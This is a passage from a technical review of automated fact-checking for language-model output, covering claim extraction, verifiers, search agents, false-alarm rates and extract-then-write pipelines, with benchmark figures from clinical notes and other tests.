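*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such losses occur. Four annotators read 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 real user prompts, and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% made a comparison without naming the other side. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, but SAFE extracted the fall without the condition. SAFE extracted an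 average of 24.5 claims per answer and missed 1.24 facts entirely, mostly relations of time or cause between statements.

VeriFact adds a repair step to SAFE. Three language models look for incomplete and missing facts, and the system acts on every problem that any of them flags. Each model's judgments matched the annotators' poorly, but together the models found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. False alarms do little damage because an unnecessary rewrite usually leaves a complete claim intact.

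On answers chosen because SAFE had trouble with them, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE and 41.7% for the next-best system. GPT-4o made these judgments and was also one of VeriFact's three repair models, which might have biased the results in VeriFact's favor. A version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still did well, with 26.3% of its claims incomplete.

Incomplete claims make answers look more accurate than they are. When annotators completed the claims by hand, 24.9% of the verdicts changed, with far fewer claims supported and more contradicted.

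Liu, Zhang and colleagues also built FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 prompts with lists of reference facts, so that evaluators can measure factual recall without choosing a target number K. The reference facts for 649 prompts from real users are verified claims from four language models' answers, while those for the other 447 prompts, which are questions from Reddit, come from highly rated human answers. GPT-4o had a precision of 83.3% and a recall of 52.4%. The smaller Qwen2.5-32B was almost as precise, at 82.8%, but its recall was lower, at 44.1%.

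The recall figures depend heavily on who wrote the reference list. GPT-4o scored 77% on the user prompts, where its own answers had helped create the list, and 17% on the Reddit questions, where no model exceeded 18%. Different people choose different facts to explain the same thing, so a score of 17% doesn't mean an answer left out four fifths of what the reader needed.

### Prompting or training the extractor

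A prompted extractor is easy to set up and works with any model. Training an extractor makes sense if it produces claims that suit a particular verifier, which Magomere and colleagues attempted with Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained it on about 13,700 extractions written by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several extractions of one sentence and becomes more likely to produce those with above-average rewards.

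The reward has three parts: correct formatting, a checklist of claim quality that another model applies, and the verifier's success. The last part is:

r = 1 − (p̄ − ℓ)²

Here ℓ is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if not, and p̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the verifier gives that each claim is supported. Suppose a sentence contains one true and one false statement, so ℓ is 0. If the extractor leaves it whole and the verifier gives it 0.9, the reward is 0.19. If the extractor splits it into two claims and the verifier gives them 0.9 and 0.1, p̄ is 0.3 and the reward rises to 0.91.

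Over six test settings, the trained 8B model reached an average F1 of 71.8, compared with 69.2 for the same model with only a prompt and 71.1 for the prompted 405B model. That is impressive given that the 405B model is about fifty times larger. But the reinforcement learning used biographies, and so did four of the six tests. On the other two, which used general questions put to ChatGPT and long Copilot answers, the prompted 8B model scored slightly higher than the trained one (68.6 to 67.2 and 60.0 to 59.2). Training looks worthwhile for someone who checks many similar texts with one verifier, but the case for it is weak when the material is mixed.

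When the model was rewarded only for the verifier's success, it learned to split less, and its F1 on the general questions fell to 64.9 or lower. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a model to decide when to split, again with the verifier's confidence as the reward. In Magomere and colleagues' tests, this method produced fewer than two claims per text. It recognized 94% of the supported Copilot answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, which makes it nearly useless for finding errors.

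### True claims that add up to a false account

Even a complete and accurate list of atomic claims can miss an error in how the original text connects them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true but the causal link is false, so if the extractor drops "because", the pipeline will score the sentence as fully correct.

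The order of events can mislead in the same way. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) describe a story in which Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the story puts her outing with John first, it seems to have provoked the violence. Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 cases built from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth new story in the shuffled order.

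They measured how well evaluators separate faithful summaries from misleading ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore got 50.5. GPT-4o-mini did better when it simply read the whole text, at 64.2, though that is still poor. Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

S_E and S_D are the shares of events and of descriptions that the source supports, α is the proportion of claims that are events, and S_EO is the share of event pairs in the right order. If a text has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but half the event pairs are reversed, it scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while its FActScore would be 1.

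DoveScore reached 65.3 on the benchmark, far above FActScore but only a point above reading the whole text, which did slightly better on the subtlest cases. These tests used small models, and stronger ones may well do better. With little extra work, a pipeline can apply these results by reading the whole text once in addition to checking the claims, and by extracting "X happened before Y" as a separate claim wherever the order matters.

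The third kind of error merges two people with the same name. Asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama-13b-chat wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach, so Wikipedia supports each claim separately. Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names and gave models retrieved passages that often covered several people. Their metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks each group against one person's page.

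| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

These scores come from human annotators, and they reverse the order of Llama and Tulu. The automatic version is more lenient. It gave Llama 86.4, missing about half of the problem. The models date from 2023, and the test deliberately uses names ambiguous enough to be a hard case. But any RAG system that searches by name can retrieve the wrong person, and citations won't reveal the error because each one supports its sentence.

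Whether a verifier can catch an error depends on how much context the claim includes. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" passes, while the more specific "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970" should fail.

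## Checking each claim against evidence

Once the extractor has listed the claims, the pipeline checks them one at a time. For a claim such as "Hanne Brekke joined the national roads authority in 1959", it writes a search query, retrieves passages and gives them to a verifier, which labels the claim as supported, refuted or not verifiable.

### From a claim to a verdict

The simplest query is the claim itself. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. A dense search converts the claim and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can find a passage that says Brekke "entered service" when the claim says "joined". Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings.

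*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that merges two ranked lists of passages. Each passage gets 1/(60 + r) points from each list it appears in, where r is its rank in that list, starting at zero. A passage that comes first in one list and third in the other gets 1/60 + 1/62, or about 0.033, while one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other gets only about 0.017. Another model then reorders the merged list, and the verifier reads at most eight passages.

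Some claims require evidence from several passages. To check "The founder of Acme was born in France", an example from the same paper, a verifier needs evidence that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. The passage for the last fact shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single search may miss it.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether errors come from searching for evidence or from judging it. They checked 293 claims from three fact-checking benchmarks with one open 9-billion-parameter model, first using small collections of passages chosen by the benchmarks' annotators. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have supported or refuted, though it had the full evidence for 33 of them. The model gave no verdict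 on 15 of those 33, and the program's consistency rules overruled its verdict on the other 18.

Rules that automatically change a model's verdict can reduce accuracy. On AVeriTeC, the benchmark of real-world claims, such rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. In one case, a claim denied that Labor Day could honor workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". When the reasoning and the verdict disagree, asking the model again is probably better than changing the verdict automatically.

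### Why "not verifiable" needs its own verdict

If a text claims that Brekke joined in 1959, a verifier that can only return "supported" or "unsupported" will return "unsupported" both when a staff register contradicts the date and when the only document available is an obituary that doesn't mention it. A third verdict separates claims the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't address, so the pipeline can identify which ones it can correct from the evidence.

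A pipeline can search again for evidence on unsupported claims, hedge or delete them, or ask a person. *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents under privacy constraints, searches again when too few of a section's claims have support. It turns the failed claims into new queries and revises the section using what it finds. Deletion needs no further search, but Song and colleagues found that the evidence on unsupported claims is usually inconclusive, so deleting them can remove true content.

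The "not enough information" verdict is also difficult for verifiers. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a competition on AVeriTeC claims in which no system scored above 0.1 on those with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Their results show that a verifier can also return this verdict when it has good evidence but fails to use it. A pipeline should therefore record whether the search returned anything relevant, because if it did, another search is unlikely to help.

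### Small verifiers

A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, which roughly matches the three verdicts. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, uses an NLI model with 435 million parameters that needs less than 1 GB of graphics memory. It divides the source document into pieces of several sizes, at most 31 in total, and compares the claim with each:

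Score = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction)

The two highest probabilities may come from different pieces. The paper illustrates this with a news story about a city council that approved a light-rail extension, which the mayor said would shorten commutes. The probabilities are invented for the example:

| Claim | P(entailment) | P(contradiction) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the plan. | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
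| The mayor opposed it. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The story doesn't mention parking, so the third claim is not verifiable, but its score is negative, like the refuted claim's. A pipeline has to look at the two probabilities separately to tell the two claims apart.

HallDetect flags a whole answer if any claim scores zero or less. It caught 96% to 100% of faulty news summaries, but only 58% to 64% of the news summaries it flagged were faulty. For dialogue summaries, that share was 21% to 22%. HallDetect may suit an auditor who rereads every flagged answer, but it is too imprecise for automatic correction.

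Small verifiers also have trouble with long documents. Dividing the text helps, unless the evidence for one claim is scattered across distant sections. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, extended a small model's input limit to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They tested it on 337 answers based on documents of about 17,500 tokens, with false statements inserted into half of the answers. The extended model detected 55% of the hallucinations, while a model limited to 8,000 tokens detected 6%. The shorter model apparently accepts a false claim when the passage that contradicts it is beyond its input limit. The extended model took about 2 milliseconds to process 512 tokens and 63 milliseconds to process 24,000, which is fast enough for live use. But its F1 score of 0.50 implies that fewer than half of its flags were correct.

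HalluGuard (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to reason before judging whether a document supports a claim. The researchers collected about 75,000 pairs of responses, one from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a model about fifty times smaller, and trained HalluGuard to prefer the larger model's responses. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Training raised balanced accuracy from 73.8% to 75.7%, close to GPT-4o's 75.9%. Without the reasoning step, balanced accuracy fell to 67.6%. HalluGuard also cites the document to explain its verdict, which helps a person review it, but it uses one label for both refuted and unverifiable claims.

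### What a large model adds

Model size makes little difference on LLM-AggreFact. Bergeron and colleagues list Llama-3.1-405B at 74.4%, below HalluGuard and the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which scored 77.4%. Errors in the benchmarks may be part of the reason. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including all the LLM-AggreFact datasets, and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases.

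After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1, prompted with nine worked examples, had the highest macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims), at 88.7 compared with MiniCheck's 81.2. The gap was larger on CoverBench, which requires complex reasoning about material such as financial tables. On that benchmark, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck scored 59.3. Four large models had selected the labels for people to recheck, which could favor similar models, although the researchers excluded those four from the ranking.

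*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) is a newer comparison that includes prices. It tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability, on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Both authors work at CustomGPT.ai, which makes neither model.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
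| Supported claims rejected | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

The rejection rates were calculated from the published counts. Astra is the stricter verifier, despite the similar accuracy figures. Whether the added strictness is worth 187 times the price depends on how much harm an accepted false claim does. Astra may be capable of better results, because the prompt told it not to write out any reasoning and it used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. A higher reasoning setting with the same prompt raised accuracy only to 74.1%, but HalluGuard's results suggest that a prompt encouraging reasoning would be worth testing.

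### Databases and search agents

A program can check an exact value without using a model to judge it. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with an evidence type and the location of its source. To check whether someone's house fund has a goal of $20,000, the program compares that figure with the stored number. To check whether a report attributes February's overspending to one-off Amazon purchases, a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage decides whether they match. The system rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve.

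*Thucy* (2025) handles claims that require a calculation. Its agents find the relevant databases, read how the tables are organized and write queries in SQL, the standard database language. The system returns the results and the queries, which a person can rerun. The main risks with a database are querying the wrong table, matching the wrong record and trusting a wrong entry.

When no database covers a claim, a search agent can look for evidence in several rounds. At each step, the agent in *FIRE* (2024) either gives a final verdict or writes another query, and it must decide once it reaches a set number of searches. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained small models to manage the whole process using 1,447 demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.8. They compared the result with models that had no search and with earlier pipelines, including VeriFastScore, a faster relative of VeriScore.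 The accuracy figures come from answers labeled by people, and the search counts are averages over two benchmarks:

| Verifier | Searches per answer | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
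| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

EAVer did best with the fewest searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The verifiers in Do Rosario and Atef's study accepted a smaller share, partly because they received the relevant document and didn't have to find it. The ranking is approximate because the systems were judged on different sets of claims. Each system extracted its own, and the scores cover only those that resembled a claim on the human list.

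More searching does not reliably improve accuracy. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), an agent modeled on FIRE judged 30 of 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly, compared with 24 after a single search. The same model judged 55 correctly when given the right evidence. On 55 climate claims, the agent got 31 right, compared with 33 after a single search. When Pavlíček and colleagues moved from their small collections to about 20 million Wikipedia passages and large web archives, accuracy after a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. None of their multi-step methods recovered the loss, and in the earlier test these methods needed two to nine times as many model calls. Improving the document collection and its ranking is probably a better first step than adding more rounds of search.

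Agents may be more useful for claims that require reading whole papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built an agent that summarizes documents, asks follow-up questions about each one and searches again if it hasn't found enough evidence. It was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE on a benchmark of claims from AI-written research reports. But agents had proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels, which may have favored verifiers that work in a similar way.

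### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate verifier raises many false alarms if few claims are wrong. Suppose 3% of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a verifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of the correct ones. It flags 24 of the 30 wrong claims and about 29 of the 970 correct ones. Its verifier precision, the share of flagged claims that are really wrong, is therefore 24/53, or about 45%. In general:

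Verifier precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of claims that are wrong, r is detection recall (the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags) and f is the share of correct claims it flags. If 20% of the claims were wrong, the same verifier would flag 160 wrong claims and 24 correct ones, for a precision of 87%. A verifier tested on error-filled drafts will therefore be less precise on drafts with few errors.

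HalluGuard's results on RAGTruth, the part of LLM-AggreFact built from RAG answers, are a real example. About 8% of the claims were unsupported. HalluGuard caught 984 of them, missed 282 and wrongly flagged 1,396 supported claims, so its precision was 41%, even though its balanced accuracy was 84%. The next table applies the measured rates of three verifiers to a text in which 3% of claims are wrong:

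| Verifier | Detection recall | Correct claims flagged | Precision if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 3% | 45% |
| HalluGuard, on RAGTruth | 78% | 9% | 21% |
| Jev | 77% | 18% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 27% | 9% |

These projections are rough because HalluGuard's rates come from a different set of claims, wrong labels make all three verifiers look worse, and benchmark claims may be harder than those in an ordinary draft. Still, a pipeline that automatically rewrote every claim Astra flagged would change correct text about ten times out of eleven.

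A second check of the flagged claims can raise precision. If a second verifier had the same rates as the hypothetical one and made independent mistakes, it would leave about 19 true alarms and one false alarm, and discard about five true alarms. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, compared with about 22 if their errors had been independent.

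### Spending more on some claims than others

Most claims in a good draft are correct, so it makes sense to start with a cheap check and use an expensive one selectively. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a system that accepts Jev's verdict when Jev is confident and sends the other claims to Astra. It matched Astra's accuracy at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of Astra's price, but accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, more than Astra alone. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random was equally accurate and cost $2.81. The saving therefore came from using Astra less often, and using Jev's confidence to choose the claims had no clear benefit.

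Pipelines can also use confidence to choose which claims need a search. Wan and colleagues' FaStfact skips the search when its first judgment is confident enough, and EAVer does the same for groups of related claims. Without this rule, EAVer made 7.7 searches per answer instead of 4.1, and its macro F1 was about two points lower.

Like uncertainty-triggered retrieval, this rule misses errors that the model is confident about. On EAVer's other benchmark, 85% of verdicts on high-confidence claims were right, compared with 67% for medium confidence and 80% for low. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims seem familiar and lead to vague searches. For instance, a search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. Obscure names lead to narrower searches and better evidence.

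FACTOR, a system from 2026, sends risky claims to stronger checks. The harm an error could cause seems as relevant here as its likelihood. A claim about a drug dose should get a stronger check than one about a birthplace, even if the verifier is equally unsure about both.

Reusing evidence reduces the number of searches without skipping any claims. A single page of the staff register could show when Brekke joined, when she retired and how long she served. EAVer groups claims about the same person or event and keeps a short summary of what it has found. It needed 4.1 searches per answer with these summaries and 5.7 without them. A cache that lasts longer than one answer needs expiry dates, or it will keep supplying outdated facts.

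Early stopping can reduce computation inside the verifier as well as the number of searches. Liu, He and colleagues' model can output its verdict after 16 of its 22 layers, which makes it 1.4 times as fast and preserves 97% of its F1 score. Stopping after 11 layers doubles the speed but preserves only 85% of the score.

### When the reference is wrong

A verifier that makes no mistakes can still raise a false alarm if the reference is wrong. The staff register may contain a typo, such as 1965 for 1956, list a different Hanne Brekke, or be out of date. Retrieved passages may also contain deliberate misinformation. If 2% of the reference entries are wrong, even this verifier will flag about 19 of the 970 correct claims in the earlier example. Its precision is then at most 61%, and a pipeline that relies on it will replace true statements with false ones.

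A better verifier can't fix this, so the pipeline has to check the source too. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively, so their agent searches the wider literature. For important corrections, a pipeline could require a second source that doesn't rely on the first. When sources disagree, it could report the conflict, which AVeriTeC treats as a fourth verdict.

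Sometimes a correct claim doesn't seem to match a correct source because the two use different names or levels of precision. In one of Seo and colleagues' ambiguous cases, the verdict depends on knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. A mismatch can also arise when a document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000. A list of alternative names and a rule for rounding would prevent some of these false alarms.

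Human labels can be wrong too, which affects the measured accuracy of every verifier. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims in their own fields, and secretly included some with known answers, most of them altered to contain an error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the existing labels. Some of a verifier's apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that the annotators missed.

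## Extracting facts first and writing from them

The simplest extract-then-write pipeline calls a language model twice, first to list facts from the sources and then to write the answer from that list.

Suppose the sources for Hanne Brekke's biography are a two-page obituary and a 40-page staff register. The first call might return:

> 1. Brekke graduated in civil engineering in 1954. (obituary, paragraph 2)
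> 2. Brekke joined the national roads authority in 1956. (register, page 17)
> 3. Brekke designed the Sundal bridge. (obituary, paragraph 3)
> 4. Brekke retired in 1991. (obituary, paragraph 5)

The writing model now has less to misread because it works from four lines instead of 42 pages, and an editor who doubts the year 1956 can go straight to page 17 of the register. But the list doesn't mention Arne Lund. If the obituary says that he designed the bridge with Brekke, the biography will still give her sole credit, and checking it against the list won't reveal the error.

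Designs differ mainly in what the writing model receives besides the list of extracted facts. Some also give it the source documents, some give it the user's original request, and some give it only the list.

### Choosing the source text before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, replace the list of rewritten facts with spans of text copied from the sources. First, the model copies out the spans that help answer the question. A program looks for each span in the documents and discards any it can't find, which removes invented quotations. The model then sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence of the future answer, and puts the groups in order. Finally, it writes one sentence at a time, choosing the next sentence to maximize:

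p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

Here s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences written so far, and Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group of spans. For Brekke, one group might contain "entered service 1 March 1956" from the register and "until her retirement in 1991" from the obituary. The model could turn these into "She worked for the roads authority from 1956 to 1991." The group also serves as the sentence's citation, so nobody has to find a source afterwards.

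The model needs the earlier sentences as context to keep the text readable. Slobodkin and colleagues compared 113 sentences written with and without this context. About 30% connected better to the preceding text when it was included, mostly because they referred back to people and things more naturally.

They compared the method with ALCE, an earlier approach in which the model writes the whole answer at once and cites entire documents. Both used Google's Gemini. Annotators judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence:

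| | ALCE | Attribute First |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering: sentences fully supported | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Question answering: time to check | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Question answering: cited text per sentence | 2,153 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Summaries: sentences fully supported | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: time to check | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Summaries: cited text per sentence | 844 tokens | 75 tokens |

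The time saved is the clearest benefit. The support figures are harder to compare, because a sentence that cites a whole document has far more text that could support it. Of the 109 Attribute First sentences that annotators marked unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited span or the one next to it. Many of these sentences may therefore be faithful to the document but cite too narrow a span.

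ALCE has an advantage in question answering too. An automatic count found that 27% of its sentences had no citation. If the annotators had counted all of those as failures, it could have scored at most about 73%, so its score of 87.6% probably leaves most of them out.

The model still sees the documents, with the chosen spans marked, so details from neighboring sentences can enter the text. This makes the citations less exact but preserves context that a list of the spans alone would lose. The human tests used a version that plans and writes in a single call, so they provide little evidence on whether writing sentence by sentence helps. Annotators rated the answers slightly less helpful than ALCE's (4.5 versus 4.7 out of 5).

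### Copying instead of rephrasing

A model can still misstate a well-chosen span when rephrasing it. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, therefore have the model build its answer as far as possible from the source's own words. They noticed that when six models answered the same 839 questions from supplied passages, those that copied more hallucinated less. Six models are too few to show that copying was the reason, since the models also differed in other ways.

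They measure copying in two ways:

Coverage = (1 / |A|) × Σ |f|

Density = (1 / |A|) × Σ |f|²

|A| is the length of the answer, and |f| is the length of each copied fragment. If a 20-word answer contains copied fragments of 10 and 5 words, its coverage is 15/20, or 0.75, and its density is (100 + 25)/20, or 6.25. If it contains 15 separate copied words instead, coverage is still 0.75 but density is also only 0.75. Density therefore shows whether the model copied whole phrases or just shared vocabulary with the source.

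Long and colleagues tested three sets of instructions. CP-Order selects relevant sentences and arranges them without adding anything. CP-Link also allows short transitions of up to 15 words. In CP-Refine, one model writes freely and then revises its draft for up to five rounds, using a second model's reviews to increase copying and improve relevance and fluency. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3 on the same set of questions. MiniCheck and AlignScore are automatic verifiers, and lower perplexity, measured with the small language model GPT-2, indicates more natural text.

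| Method | MiniCheck | AlignScore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer with citations | 62.3 | 64.5 | 34.6 |
| CP-Order | 75.5 | 92.9 | 59.1 |
| CP-Link | 70.6 | 72.5 | 34.2 |
| CP-Refine | 77.1 | 90.0 | 22.6 |

CP-Refine looks like the best compromise. But copying from the source raises verifier scores almost automatically, and those scores don't measure whether the answer includes the right sentences or whether the source was correct.

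The researchers also trained small models to prefer answers that copy more from the source passage, using only 365 questions. On FaithEval, a benchmark of passages altered to contain false statements, the trained Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 92.8% of the time. The untrained version did so 67.1% of the time when told to answer from the passage, and the best rival training method reached 80.2%. However, 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval, so the model had been trained on questions very similar to those in the test, though not the same ones.

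FaithEval counts it as a success when the model repeats a false statement from its source. Following the source is useful if the source is a company's own price list and the model learned last year's prices in training, but dangerous if the source is an unreliable web page. Long and colleagues warn that their method can reproduce errors in the source material.

Copying also helps less when no sentence in the source answers the question directly. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% on questions where the expert annotators had agreed on the answer from the start. When they had first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and the newer Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell slightly.

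### What gets lost between the two calls

Freeman and colleagues at Trane Technologies tested the strictest version of the design, in which the writing model receives only the extracted facts. They had no source documents and extracted the facts from the user's request. The request was for a project plan for a system that collects and stores sensor data. The plan had to cover three sprints (short periods of work) and list each sprint's tasks, effort estimates, dependencies, acceptance criteria and responsible teams.

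In the first call, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat listed the concrete requirements and data points in bullets. In the second, it wrote the plan from that list. The same model then compared this plan with one written directly from the request and, over 100 runs, rated the two-call plan better 34 times, equal 25 times and worse 41 times.

The worse plans were well organized but tended to leave out monitoring and alerts, automated testing and release (CI/CD), documentation and security hardening. Freeman and colleagues conclude that the extraction step kept the named parts of the system but lost the requirements that applied to the whole project. They write that the original request named the missing items, but the request printed in their appendix mentions none of them. It asks for a "comprehensive" plan and lists DevOps and Security among the teams. A model that reads the full request may infer from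 these cues that the plan needs monitoring and documentation, but a list of "concrete factual requirements" omits the cues. If so, the pipeline lost requirements that the user had only implied, and that loss is harder to detect than the loss of a stated requirement.

In a second version, the writing model received the original request along with the facts and used the request as a checklist. The judge rated this version better than a direct answer in 8 of 10 runs, equal in one and worse in one. The fix makes sense and requires only a longer prompt, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

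One problem is that the judge's instructions labeled one answer "Control" and the other "Method". Another of Freeman and colleagues' tests used the same project plan but sent the request unchanged, repeating it until two consecutive answers were similar. The judge then compared the last answer with the first, and preferred the last in 75 runs and the first in only 7. Stopping when two answers agree might improve the result a little, but such a large gap suggests that the judge favored whichever answer was labeled "Method".

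If so, the unchanged request also won about 8 times out of 10, and the second version may only have undone the damage. The first version lost 34 to 41 despite the favorable label, so it looks worse than that near-even split suggests.

According to the main text, the writing model in the first version didn't see the original request, but its prompt in the appendix includes the request. If the researchers used that prompt, the two versions differed only in how strongly they told the model to follow the request, and lost context can't explain why their results differed.

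Freeman and colleagues got their most striking result by adding information to the equipment records. They asked the model why an air-conditioning system was blowing warm air, first with bare records and then with enriched ones. The bare record listed only a jammed valve. The enriched record also included the type of valve, the fact that it was stuck closed, and an explanation that this causes the compressor to overheat. The judge preferred the answer from the enriched records in all 100 runs. A human reviewer who read 20 of the comparisons agreed that those answers were more useful, but was less tolerant of wordiness than the judge.

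This benefit is realistic for a company with good equipment data, but the enriched record already contained most of the diagnosis. The test shows that a model does better when someone supplies the relevant facts, but not that it can reliably extract them itself.

None of these tests counted false claims. The judge gave one overall verdict for accuracy, clarity and directness, so an answer could win a comparison because of its layout. Each set of runs also repeated a single request, so the figures show how much the model's answers to that request varied. Other requests could give different results.

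### Fact lists in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a test of the same design in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from the transcripts of 25 primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for statements that the transcript didn't support, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. A senior doctor settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

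In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. The table compares this method with a single call that used a structured prompt.

| Errors in 25 notes | Single call | Fact list first |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 29 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 |

Hallucinations rose from 9 to 54, or from about one for every three notes to two per note. This experiment produced more than a quarter of all the hallucinations across the study's 18 experiments. Asgari and colleagues considered the increase too large for the method to be useful and left the method out of their safety assessment.

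The two setups used different prompts, so the fact list may not account for the whole increase. But major hallucinations and omissions also rose compared with the team's original prompt, so the list is the most likely cause. No verifier checked the facts before the model wrote from them, so the result doesn't show whether a check would have helped.

Asgari and colleagues don't explain why the list did so much harm. It may be because facts in a conversation depend heavily on context. If a doctor asks about chest pain and the patient says "not since last week", an extractor might write "chest pain" or "no chest pain", and both are misleading. A model that sees only the list can't recover the original meaning, and it may fill the gaps with what usually appears in such a note.

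Revising the prompt for a single call worked much better. The new prompt told the model to include important negative findings, keep quantities and mark a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, major omissions from 24 to 10 and minor omissions from 114 to 74.

Asgari and colleagues also had the model fill in a form with fixed fields. Revising the form's instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to 0 and minor omissions from 130 to 54, while hallucinations went from 4 to 3. Like a fact list, the form divides the content into small pieces, but it also specifies what to look for. The completed form was the note itself, so no second model call could introduce errors by rewriting it.

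These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 2 of 100 clinical summaries and left out relevant information in 25. The evaluation didn't include fact lists. But if omissions are now the main problem, an extra step that can drop information seems a poor choice for this task.

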